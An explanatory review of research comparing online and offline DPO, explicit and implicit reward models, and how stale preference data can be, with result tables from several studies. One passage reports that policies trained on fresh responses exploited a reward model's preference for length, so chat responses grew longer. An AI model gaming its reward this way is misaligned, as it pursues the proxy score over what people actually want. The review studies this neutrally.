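*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* used a general language model, Google's PaLM 2-L, to choose between responses from the policy, the much smaller PaLM 2-XS. The offline versions trained on existing pairs with human labels. Besides DPO and IPO, the researchers tried SLiC, a loss that stops pushing two responses apart once the gap passes a set margin. The table gives human raters' verdicts in percent.

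| Task and loss | Online better | Tie | Offline better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, DPO | 63.7 | 28.6 | 7.7 |
| Summarization, IPO | 64.8 | 31.5 | 3.7 |
| Summarization, SLiC | 71.4 | 27.0 | 1.6 |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.6 | 21.2 | 20.2 |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.3 | 35.9 | 3.8 |

In a four-way comparison on summarization, raters preferred online DPO 58% of the time and offline DPO 7%. Two systems that used reinforcement learning with a fixed reward model won 6% and 3%, and the rest were ties.

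The online runs used a different labeller as well as fresh responses, and online DPO's advantage over offline DPO depended heavily on the labeller. As judged by Gemini Pro, online DPO won 82% of comparisons with PaLM 2-L as the labeller, 47% with a smaller labeller, and 36% with one the same size as the policy. Human raters gave the version with the policy-sized labeller almost the same average quality score as offline DPO, 3.41 against 3.46 out of 5.

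The researchers also ran online DPO with the reward model from one of the reinforcement learning systems. Online DPO beat that system, so the direct loss worked better than reinforcement learning when both used the same reward model. But it won fewer than 30% of comparisons with online DPO that used PaLM 2-L's labels directly. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* attributes this to the fixed reward model, which may become less accurate as the policy's responses move away from those it was trained on. Human labels were impractical because it took about 256,000 sampled responses to change the policy visibly.

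Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, measured how much an explicit reward model helps without fresh responses. Their 2.8-billion-parameter offline DPO policy had an average win rate of 63.3%. They then fitted an explicit reward model to the same pairs. Training the policy on that model's predicted probabilities as well as the original labels raised the average to 68.0%. Three rounds of iterative DPO, with the explicit model labelling new responses, reached 72.7%. The explicit model therefore closed half the gap between offline and iterative DPO without any new responses. This split is approximate, because iterative DPO used the model's labels but not its probabilities.

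Fresh data can also amplify a labeller's mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 45% of the original labels, the explicit reward model learned from nearly random choices. Iterative DPO then won 11.3% of comparisons on average, while offline DPO won 37.6%.

### Refreshing the responses every few steps

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the labeller the same across runs and varied how often they refreshed the responses. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and used a separate copy of the policy to write the responses. They updated this copy after every training step in online DPO and never in offline DPO, where every response came from the starting model. They called anything in between semi-online. Iterative DPO also falls in between, and usually makes a whole pass through the data before each refresh.

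For chat, an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model scored several responses to each prompt, and DPO trained on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. For mathematics, a program checked the answers. The researchers also ran GRPO with the same sources of reward. The first three result columns give percent accuracy on mathematics tests, and the last two give scores on chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4 models.

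| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | | |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | | | | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
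| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On all five tests, offline DPO achieved roughly half of online DPO's improvement over the starting model. Both methods used labels from the same source, so a better labeller can't explain the difference. Online DPO and GRPO did about equally well overall, with GRPO ahead on Arena-Hard and behind on AlpacaEval. For these tasks, whether training used a direct loss or reinforcement learning mattered much less than whether it used fresh responses.

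The responses didn't have to be completely fresh. In mathematics, updating the copy every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step. In chat, updating every 100 steps made training unstable, but updating every 5 or 10 steps usually came close to fully online training. The chat runs had only 1,000 prompts, all of which were used within 32 steps. Less frequent updates save time because many responses can be generated in parallel while training continues.

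*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why refreshing the data in batches can be enough. Training on the first batch moves the policy closer to the best policy, so the next batch contains more informative comparisons. The argument applies only when something can label each new batch as it arrives.

Training on fresh responses also exploited the reward model's flaws. The reward model favoured length, so chat responses grew longer during training, and Lanchantin and colleagues therefore chose their final models by a length-adjusted score. Online DPO on chat prompts alone also lowered MATH500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%.

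### A fresh reference policy

Online methods often update the reference policy along with the responses, and this can account for some of their advantage. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on its own responses throughout. The model scored 50 with a fixed reference policy, 68 when the reference was updated every 2,000 steps, and 73 when it was updated every 200.

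The reason is that DPO's gradient is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the gap between the two implicit rewards. At a gap of 3, the gradient is about a tenth as strong as at zero. Making the current policy the new reference resets every gap to zero, so the policy can keep learning from similar pairs. It also removes the pull towards the original policy, but Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs were more likely to collapse into very short answers when they kept the old reference.

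### When outside data works better

A model's own responses are useful only if some of them are good. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several models for two rounds of DPO, using either fixed responses from the UltraFeedback dataset or the model's own. The same preference model labelled both kinds. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates, in percent.

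| Training data | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Fixed | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Fixed, then fixed | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Fixed, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then fixed | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama 3, which had already been through extensive post-training, always gained more from its own responses than from fixed data. Zephyr started out much weaker and did best with fixed data first and its own responses second. Phi-2 always did better with fixed data, but nothing helped it much. Sun and colleagues suggest that a weak model needs varied examples from other sources before it can produce responses worth comparing.

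They then trained Zephyr on responses from Llama 3, which were better than the UltraFeedback ones but less varied. In the first round, this raised its win rate by 5.4 points, far less than the 12.7 from UltraFeedback. In the second round, once Zephyr had been trained on UltraFeedback, Llama 3's responses added 8.6 points and Zephyr's own added 12.5. Quality mattered more by then, but Zephyr still improved most when trained on its own responses.

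Their rule for choosing the data is to have the preference model compare the policy's responses with the fixed ones, then train on whichever set wins more often. The rule chose correctly in eight of the nine cases in the table, all except Zephyr after a first round of training on its own responses.

In *CroCo* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter multilingual model gained at most 1.7 points from DPO on another model's responses, much less than from DPO on its own. The paper attributes the difference to the source of the responses, not their quality, but the other model had only 3 billion parameters, so quality could still be part of the explanation. Quality is certainly a problem when preference data is still used after the system that produced it has been replaced. *StalePO* (2026) describes translation datasets in which even the preferred translation is worse than what the current model writes,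 and the model learns little from them with plain DPO.

### How stale the data can be

In reinforcement learning on language models, the main reason to use less fresh data is speed. Generating long responses takes most of the training time. Developers can save time by training on one batch while the system generates the next, as *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proposed, or by using each batch for many updates.

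Reusing data can lower accuracy. When *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) raised the number of updates per batch from 4 to 16, GRPO and two related methods all got worse. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain part of the problem in *Stable Asynchrony*. These methods correct for old data by weighting each response according to how much more or less probable it has become under the current policy. As the policy changes, a few responses get very large weights and dominate the update. Huang and colleagues kept training stable on data up to 128 steps old by taking smaller steps when this happens and reducing the variance of each update.

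Other objectives are designed to work with old data. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) reports that its off-policy method beat online DPO and kept its accuracy as the data got older. The method in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and programming while using fewer samples. So how fresh the data must be depends on the loss as well as the task.

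*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) tested much heavier reuse, at a setting of 1,024, and found that the old responses still contained useful information. The instability came from updates that lowered the probability of responses the current policy was already unlikely to write. This fits Tang and colleagues' experiments, where the order of the data mattered for IPO, which lowers the probability of rejected responses, but not for Best-of-2, which only imitates the preferred ones.

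## The same data, checkpoint and optimizer, with and without a reward model

Tang and colleagues found that their online policy beat their offline one, even though the model that labelled the online policy's responses had learned only from the offline policy's training pairs. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of this advantage. They trained language models, with and without a reward model, to summarize forum posts, using the same human comparisons, starting checkpoint and loss. The reward model raised the win rate by about 6 points. They think this is because judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a reward model needs fewer comparisons than a policy does. Their experiment is among the best controlled in this field, but its results fit about as well with a simpler explanation, that a policy learns more from its own summaries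 than from other systems'.

### Why the reward model should add nothing

The puzzle rests on the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let $X$ stand for people's preferences, $D$ for the recorded comparisons, $r_\phi$ for a reward model fitted to $D$, and $\pi$ for a policy trained on $r_\phi$. If each of these depends on $X$ only through the one before it, then

$$I(X;\pi)\;\le\;I(X;r_\phi)\;\le\;I(X;D),$$

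where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The 92,900 comparisons in this experiment hold at most 92,900 bits about people's preferences, one for each choice. A reward model can lose some of that information when it is fitted. It can then label millions of new summaries, but those labels contain nothing about people's preferences that wasn't in the comparisons or the starting model.

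Sampling from the policy doesn't add information either. In PEBBLE, the robot's unlabelled movements contained information about how its body works. Text has no such unknowns, because adding a given token to a response always produces the same longer response.

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) points out that the inequality applies only to a closed system. The paper gives verifiers and environments as examples of outside signals that can make synthetic data useful. A labeller such as PaLM 2-L is another, because it adds information that isn't in the policy or its training pairs. Swamy and colleagues' main experiment had no such outside signal during training.

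The inequality also doesn't account for limits on computation. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that ordinary information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, and that a limited one can learn more from data after a mechanical transformation. A solved Sudoku contains no information that the unsolved puzzle lacked, but it is much more useful to someone who can't solve the puzzle. So the inequality limits what any method could learn from the comparisons, but it doesn't determine which method will get closest to that limit.

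### When both methods must find the same policy

Swamy and colleagues also prove that, under ideal conditions, learning a reward model first makes no difference. They call an ordinary explicit reward model global, because it reads a whole response before scoring it. A local reward model adds up a policy's log-probabilities token by token:

$$r_\pi(x,y)=\sum_t\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\log\pi(y\mid x).$$

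Every policy is therefore also a local reward model. DPO's implicit reward is a local reward measured relative to the reference policy and multiplied by $\beta$.

The simpler of their two theorems replaces the reference policy with an entropy bonus in the second stage. The bonus is larger when the policy spreads its probability over more responses. The theorem assumes that the global reward model can represent exactly the same scoring functions as the local ones, and that training always finds the exact optimum.

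The proof is short. Fitting the reward model and fitting the policy directly both minimize the Bradley-Terry loss over the same set of functions, so they have the same solutions. Take any solution and write it as $\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)$. With the entropy bonus, the best policy for a reward $r$ gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r}$. Here

$$e^{\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)}=\hat\pi(y\mid x),$$

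and these probabilities already sum to 1. Reinforcement learning therefore returns $\hat\pi$, the policy that direct training had already found.

The second theorem adds a reference policy and shows that the same conclusion holds for DPO. It also assumes that the policy network can represent the best of all possible policies for both the DPO loss and the loss without a reference. The proof again uses the fact that a policy is the best one for its own implicit reward.

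Both theorems hold no matter how few of the possible responses the data covers. But they show only that the two methods have the same set of solutions, so two real training runs can still end at different policies.

### The summarization experiment

Swamy and colleagues used open language models from the Pythia family, with 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. They first trained each model on about 117,000 human-written summaries. All later training started from these supervised fine-tuned (SFT) models.

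For offline DPO, they trained the SFT model on the human comparisons. For online DPO, they went through four steps:

1. They trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from a copy of the SFT model.
2. A policy, either the SFT model or the offline DPO model, wrote 25 summaries of each post.
3. The reward model ranked them, and the highest and lowest became a new preference pair.
4. The policy trained on the new pairs with the DPO loss.

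Using DPO in both cases removes PPO's value function, clipping and tuning from the comparison. It also means the policy was trained only on which summary ranked first and which ranked last, not on the reward model's scores. So the advantage can't come from graded scores, which may have helped PPO in Xu and colleagues' safety experiment.

GPT-4o compared each model's summaries of 600 posts with human-written ones. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won, averaged over three runs.

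| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Starting from the SFT model and training for the same number of steps, online DPO beat offline DPO by 6.4 points with the smaller model and 5.9 with the larger. Online DPO also improved models that had already been through offline DPO, by 9.6 and 4.5 points, without new human labels. A second pass of offline DPO added only 2.5 points to the smaller model. With 600 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 6-point leads are probably real, but the difference between the last two results for the larger model could easily be chance.

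The comparison that starts from the SFT model is the cleanest. When online DPO started from the offline DPO model, it also used that model as its reference policy, whereas offline DPO used the SFT model. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* found, with a different model, that changing the reference can improve results by itself.

Even in the cleaner comparison, the two runs used slightly different objectives. The policy generated its summaries at a temperature of 0.1, which makes it choose its most probable tokens nearly every time. To match this, online DPO multiplied the network's raw outputs by 10 before converting them to probabilities. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* lists this step only for online DPO. The multiplication makes the loss more sensitive to small changes in the network.

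The training was also "online" only in a weak sense, because the policy generated all its summaries before training began and never refreshed them. Lanchantin and colleagues called this kind of training offline and found that it achieved only about half the improvement of DPO with constantly refreshed responses. Swamy and colleagues may therefore have underestimated the benefit of combining a reward model with fresh data.

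### Explanations that Swamy and colleagues rejected

Swamy and colleagues argue that offline training doesn't do worse just because it is a harder optimization problem, since both methods used the same loss and number of steps. They also tested a subtler version of this explanation, that extra examples reduce the computation needed even if they add no information, just as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier. They generated summaries for the posts in the SFT dataset as well, which nearly tripled the data for online DPO. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger.

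A common argument for reward models is that they let a policy learn from unlabelled prompts. In this experiment, such prompts added almost nothing. But the policy already had a fresh pair for every post in the preference data, and the added posts were of the same kind. The test shows that a second set of fresh pairs helped little, but it doesn't show how much the first set helped.

Another explanation is that offline DPO doesn't keep the policy close enough to the reference, because it has no KL penalty on the policy's own responses. Swamy and colleagues point out that adding such a penalty didn't fully close the gap in earlier studies, and that SimPO, a direct method with no reference policy, performs well on several benchmarks. They also argue that their online and offline runs used the same regularizer. That last argument is weak because the regularizer acted on different responses in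 each run, and that difference would cause the gap if this explanation were right.

Reward models might also make better use of varied data. The human comparisons covered summaries from many systems, so Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset. The 1.4-billion-parameter SFT model wrote two summaries of each post, and GPT-4o picked the better one. Offline DPO on these pairs won 56.8% of comparisons. Online DPO won 58.8% when it started from the SFT model and 65.2% when it started from the offline DPO model. Swamy and colleagues stress the last result because it is 8.4 points above offline DPO, even though all the summaries in the dataset came from one model.

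The middle result may be more informative. With the human comparisons, online DPO from the SFT model led offline DPO by 6.4 points. When offline DPO also learned from the SFT model's own summaries, the lead shrank to 2 points, which could be chance. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, since both methods were then learning from the same kind of summaries, labeled by the reward model for online DPO and by GPT-4o for offline DPO. But the smaller lead suggests that much of the original lead came from using the policy's own summaries rather than from the reward model. The 8.4-point gain is harder to interpret because it followed twice as many training steps and a change of reference policy, and this experiment had no second pass of offline DPO for comparison.

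Swamy and colleagues reject the idea that a policy's own samples are valuable in themselves, mainly because of the data-processing inequality. They add that, given a reward model, one could in principle calculate the best policy without sampling anything. These are arguments rather than experimental tests, and they don't rule out that the samples help a network with limited training. Testing this would require training a policy on its own fresh summaries without a separate reward model.

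Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, tried something close to this with chat models. After a first round of DPO, they had the policy generate new responses and used its implicit reward to pick the better ones for further rounds. Length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose by more than 8% for every base model tested, with no outside feedback. Their method also corrected for response length and mixed in earlier data, so the new responses may not account for the whole gain. Still, the result shows that a policy can improve by training on its own samples without an explicit reward model.

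Using an explicit reward model without fresh responses also helped in the experiment by Zhang, Zhou and Cai. So there is evidence that reward models and fresh responses can each help without the other, though it comes from different models and tasks.

### Three kinds of reward model

The last of the five explanations is that explicit reward models generalize better to unfamiliar responses. To test this, Swamy and colleagues trained three kinds of reward model on the human comparisons: a global one, a local one with no reference policy, and DPO's implicit reward. The table gives the models' likelihood scores on held-out comparisons, where random guessing would score 0.5.

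| Reward model | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO's implicit reward | 0.526 | 0.545 |
| Local, no reference policy | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| Global | 0.593 | 0.610 |

These scores measure how much probability a model gives to the choices people made, so they depend on the size of the reward gaps as well as their direction. A model that ranked every pair correctly but always with a gap of 0.1 would score only 0.525. DPO's low score may be partly due to small gaps.

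Best-of-N sampling avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking. Swamy and colleagues drew up to 25 summaries from the SFT or offline DPO policy, kept the one each reward model ranked highest, and had GPT-4o judge it. Once N was large enough, the three reward models came out in the same order as in the table, for both model sizes and both policies. Selecting with DPO's implicit reward was better than taking a single sample, even when the summaries came from the DPO policy itself, but selecting with the global reward model worked better.

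However, the global model trained with a learning rate ten times that of the other two models and batches half the size. Swamy and colleagues had found that DPO produced much better policies with a low learning rate, but the best rate for writing summaries isn't necessarily the best for ranking them. Some of the global model's advantage could come from these differences.

Swamy and colleagues accept that the global model generalizes better, but they don't consider this a complete explanation. They also wanted to know why the global model was already ahead on comparisons like those it had trained on.

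### Judging a summary and writing one

The proposed explanation is that the task has a generation-verification gap, meaning that it is easier to check an answer than to produce one. In a maze, a short rule is enough to check that a finished path reaches the exit without crossing a wall. To produce such a path, a policy has to choose the right turn at every junction.

The token-by-token form of a language model makes the difference precise. Suppose a first word can be $a$ or $b$, and each can be followed by three endings. The three responses that start with $a$ have rewards of 2, 0 and 0, and all those that start with $b$ have a reward of 1. With the entropy bonus, the value of a first word is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the rewards that can follow it:

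$$Q(a)=\log(e^2+1+1)\approx2.24,\qquad Q(b)=\log(3e)\approx2.10.$$

The best policy therefore starts with $a$ about 54% of the time. A global reward model only has to score the six finished responses, but a policy's probability for the first word has to reflect every ending that could follow. The summaries in this experiment could be 53 tokens long, so the number of possible endings is enormous.

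This alone doesn't explain why direct training would need more data. If the reward model and the policy can represent the same scoring functions, as the theorems assume, there are as many policies as reward models to choose from. Swamy and colleagues therefore also assume that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complex ones, even when the network is large enough for both. A two-stage method can then find a simple reward model first and search only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas direct training searches through all policies.

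They prove that if direct training could be restricted to this smaller set, it would find the same policy as the two-stage method, provided the policy network can represent every policy in the set. The theorem holds for any chosen set of reward functions. It doesn't show that the reward models people actually train are simple, or that their simplicity is what improves the policy.

To support the claim that summaries are easy to judge, Swamy and colleagues compared reward models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. All three did almost equally well at picking the best of up to 25 summaries, whether the summaries came from the largest policy or the smallest. A larger policy, however, wrote better summaries. This fits the idea that a small network is enough for judging, but each set of summaries came from a single policy at a low temperature, so the summaries may have been too similar to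 reveal the advantage of a better reward model.

Reward-model size mattered more in a recent experiment that used the reward model for training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained Qwen3 policies on creative writing with online DPO. Reward models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters judged pairs of new stories from the policy. Among reward models that answered without writing out their reasoning, larger ones produced a better 4-billion-parameter policy, and the gains continued even when the reward model was larger than the policy. Ivison and colleagues had also found that a larger reward model helped with mathematics, though with little else.

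This means the finding about small reward models may not extend beyond short summaries, but it doesn't refute the generation-verification gap. Raychev and colleagues warn that their result doesn't establish that judging is intrinsically harder than writing. They measured quality with a 32-billion-parameter judge from the same family as the smaller judges, which were trained on its labels. A larger judge may therefore have helped partly by copying the 32-billion-parameter judge more closely.

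They also found that a judge's accuracy on fixed pairs poorly predicted its value in training. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but judges that answered directly produced policies with higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched settings. Swamy and colleagues' likelihood and best-of-N results might therefore not predict which reward model would train the best policy.

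### Removing the gap

If the explanation is right, a reward model should stop helping on tasks where judging an output is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways with the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

They first made writing easier by asking for summaries of only two words. GPT-4o wrote pairs of summaries, chose the better of each pair, and later judged the results on 6,000 posts. The SFT model won 6.3% of comparisons with GPT-4o's summaries, offline DPO won 21.9%, and online DPO starting from the offline DPO model won 23.2%. Online DPO added 1.3 points, compared with 9.6 for full-length summaries.

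They then made judging harder by scoring summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written reference. Neither the policy nor the reward model was given the reference. A perfect reward model would have to encode the reference for every post, and a policy that encoded the same information could copy it. The researchers made each training pair from the highest- and lowest-scoring of 25 summaries generated by the SFT model.

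| Training | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 0.354 |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 0.352 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 0.358 |

Online DPO didn't help, while a second pass of offline DPO helped slightly, so the offline policy hadn't reached its limit.

Both results match the prediction, but other explanations fit them too. A policy that writes two words at a temperature of 0.1 will often repeat itself, so the best and worst of 25 samples may be nearly identical, leaving little to learn from. Short answers also make it easier for a fixed dataset to cover what the policy might write. With ROUGE-L, the reward model had to predict similarity to a text that wasn't in its input, so its rankings were probably poor, and an inaccurate reward model shouldn't help under any theory of why reward models help.

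Another possible test is to vary the amount of data. With unlimited comparisons, direct training should learn everything a simple reward model could offer, so the gap should disappear. When Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller parts of the dataset, online DPO's lead stayed roughly constant. They conclude that even the full dataset is far too small to determine the best policy. That may be true, but then neither a steady gap nor a shrinking one would count against the hypothesis. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), however, reports that explicit reward learning pulls ahead of DPO-style reward learning as samples become scarcer, which would fit a real difference in how much data the two need.

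Swamy and colleagues also expect a reward model to help more on tasks that require longer planning, such as extended conversations, robotics and work by AI agents. The robot experiments so far offer little support for this, since PPL, which doesn't use a reward model, roughly matched PEBBLE, which does.

### Judging without being able to write

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) challenge one step in this explanation in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* Swamy and colleagues attribute the lower scores of local reward models to the difficulty of learning to write good responses, since a local reward model is also a policy. Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can judge responses perfectly without learning to write good ones.

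The proof relies on the implicit reward depending on how much a response's probability has changed rather than on the probability itself. Suppose a correct answer must score at least $\delta$ higher than any incorrect one. The proof constructs a policy that meets this requirement while raising the total probability of correct answers by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If $\delta$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, the factor is about 2.7. A model that starts with a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer can therefore learn to score every correct answer above every incorrect one, yet its chance of writing a correct answer can remain below three in a billion.

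Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no fast general method is known for finding one. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from the 1-billion-parameter Pythia to tell correct routes from incorrect ones. On new networks, the implicit reward model was right 99.3% of the time and the explicit one 98.0%. The policy that defines the implicit reward produced no correct routes, even for the networks it had trained on.

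So a generation-verification gap doesn't by itself make an implicit reward less accurate, and the poor scores of DPO and local rewards on summaries need another explanation. Razin and colleagues argue that implicit rewards depend too much on the particular tokens in a response. But their experiment supports the broader idea that direct training on comparisons can produce a policy that is much better at judging responses than at writing them. Such a policy needs further training to write the responses it can already recognize as good, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that its own implicit reward can sometimes guide that training.

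## How well explicit and implicit reward models judge new responses

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they left open whether its policies would handle unfamiliar inputs as well as policies trained with an explicit reward model, and what over-optimization would look like without a separate reward to over-optimize. Later work partly answers both questions. Explicit reward models usually judge unfamiliar responses a little better, though not on every kind of new material. With either method, training a policy too far makes it worse.

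### Accuracy on other datasets

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same comparisons, starting from the same language models. They trained each model on Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on pairs from five others. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

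| Training data | Own dataset, implicit | Own dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0 | 77.7 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 72.3 | 71.6 | 63.1 | 66.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8 | 80.5 | 65.4 | 67.9 |

Explicit and implicit reward models were equally accurate, on average, on the datasets they were trained on. On other datasets, the explicit models led by about 3 points, and by 7 at most. Guessing would score 50%, so 3 points is a real advantage, but accuracy fell by far more than that on new data, by 10 points for the explicit models and 13 for the implicit ones.

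A new dataset changes both the prompts and the style of the responses, so Lin and colleagues also tested each change separately. In one test, they trained the reward models on summaries of forum posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. In another, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but used responses from a newer model, Llama 3, and had GPT-4 judge them. The implicit reward model did worse than the explicit one in both tests.

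The smallest model was an exception when trained on Chatbot Arena. Its implicit reward ranked UltraFeedback and Nectar pairs about a point more accurately than its explicit reward. On RewardBench, a collection of harder tests, the implicit reward averaged 60% and the explicit reward 56%. After training on either of the other two datasets, the explicit reward scored 6 to 7 points higher on RewardBench than the implicit reward.

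### Learning the words instead of the meaning

Razin and colleagues trace the difference to how each kind of model computes its score. An explicit reward model turns the whole response into a vector $h$, the network's internal summary of the text, and the score is a weighted sum of the vector's entries. If training adjusts only those weights, one gradient step on a pair changes the score of some other response, with vector $h'$, by

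$$\Delta r = c\,\big\langle h',\,h_w-h_l\big\rangle,$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the vectors of the preferred and rejected responses and $c$ is positive. The wording matters only through the vectors. Language models tend to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, so a paraphrase of the preferred response also gains.

An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Suppose a model can answer a question with "Yes" (probability 0.5), "Sure" (0.3), "No" (0.15) or "Nope" (0.05), and people prefer "Yes" to "No". A small DPO step raises the network's raw output for "Yes" by $\delta$ and lowers its raw output for "No" by $\delta$. The probabilities must still sum to 1, so the log-probabilities of "Sure" and "Nope" both fall by $(0.5-0.15)\,\delta=0.35\,\delta$. The step therefore lowers the reward of "Sure", even though it means the same as "Yes", and doesn't teach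 the model whether "Sure" is better than "Nope", because both rewards fall by the same amount.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. If responses are one token long and the vectors stay fixed, an implicit reward model never does better than chance on pairs of tokens missing from its training data. An explicit model can rank such pairs correctly if the vectors separate good responses from bad ones.

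In longer responses, the effect can even reverse the ranking. Training makes the exact words of the preferred response more likely in similar contexts, which makes other words that would fit there less likely, including those of a paraphrase. The opposite happens with the rejected response, so its paraphrases become more likely.

To test for this, the researchers used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four agreeing responses as the preferred ones and four disagreeing responses as the rejected ones. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models still scored 100%, while the implicit models scored about 2%, far below chance. But the training data contained only eight responses, so the models could identify the right answer from the wording alone, which made this close to a worst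 case.

Their larger tests used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The next table gives percent accuracy. For the models trained on UltraFeedback, the "reworded" test used responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, and the new subjects were mathematics and code. For the models trained on mathematics, the reworded test used a different set of mathematics pairs, and the new subjects were chat and code.

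| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same kind | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| | Reworded | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| | New subjects | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| | Reworded | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| | New subjects | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The mathematics models fit the explanation very well. The UltraFeedback results fit less neatly, because rewording lowered the explicit models' accuracy by 9 points and the implicit models' by only 4. Razin and colleagues reply that ordinary test responses are already worded differently from the training ones, so the implicit models had already lost most of the accuracy they would lose to rewording. But Lin and colleagues found a gap of only 2 points between the two kinds of model on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, not 11. They had tuned both kinds for accuracy on that dataset, which may account for some of the difference.

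The two studies also disagree about new subjects. After training on UltraFeedback, Razin and colleagues' implicit models scored 10 points higher than their explicit ones on mathematics and code. With Lin and colleagues' smallest model, trained on the same dataset, the explicit reward scored 11 points higher than the implicit one on RewardBench's reasoning questions. The advantage of explicit models therefore seems fairly dependable for familiar tasks that are worded differently, but not for new tasks.

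Razin and colleagues also tested whether the gap arises because an implicit reward adds up scores from every position in a response, or because it subtracts the reference policy's log-probability. Neither difference explained the gap. These results, along with their finding that a policy can verify routes it cannot produce, count against the idea that implicit rewards are inaccurate because writing a response is harder than judging one. They accept that the greater difficulty of writing may still explain why the resulting policies differ in quality.

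### Fitting random labels

Zhang and colleagues, whose preference-distillation method closed half the gap between offline and iterative DPO, compared explicit and implicit reward models on new responses. They drew between 2 and 16 responses to each prompt and had each model pick the best and worst. The explicit model was more accurate at every sample size.

They also trained both models on HH-RLHF with random labels, starting from the same 1.4-billion-parameter checkpoint and using the same learning rate. Over three passes through the data, the implicit model memorized nearly all of the labels, and its predictions on real preferences got worse. The explicit model's loss stayed near that of random guessing.

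Zhang and colleagues conclude that the implicit reward model is more flexible because its output layer has about 103 million parameters, compared with about 2,000 in the explicit model. The output layer can't be the whole reason, because training also adjusted the rest of the network, which is large enough in both models to memorize a great deal. An implicit reward is also a sum of hundreds of token scores, so the same learning rate may change it much faster. Noisy human labels require more care when a model easily memorizes individual responses.

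### From a better judge to a better policy

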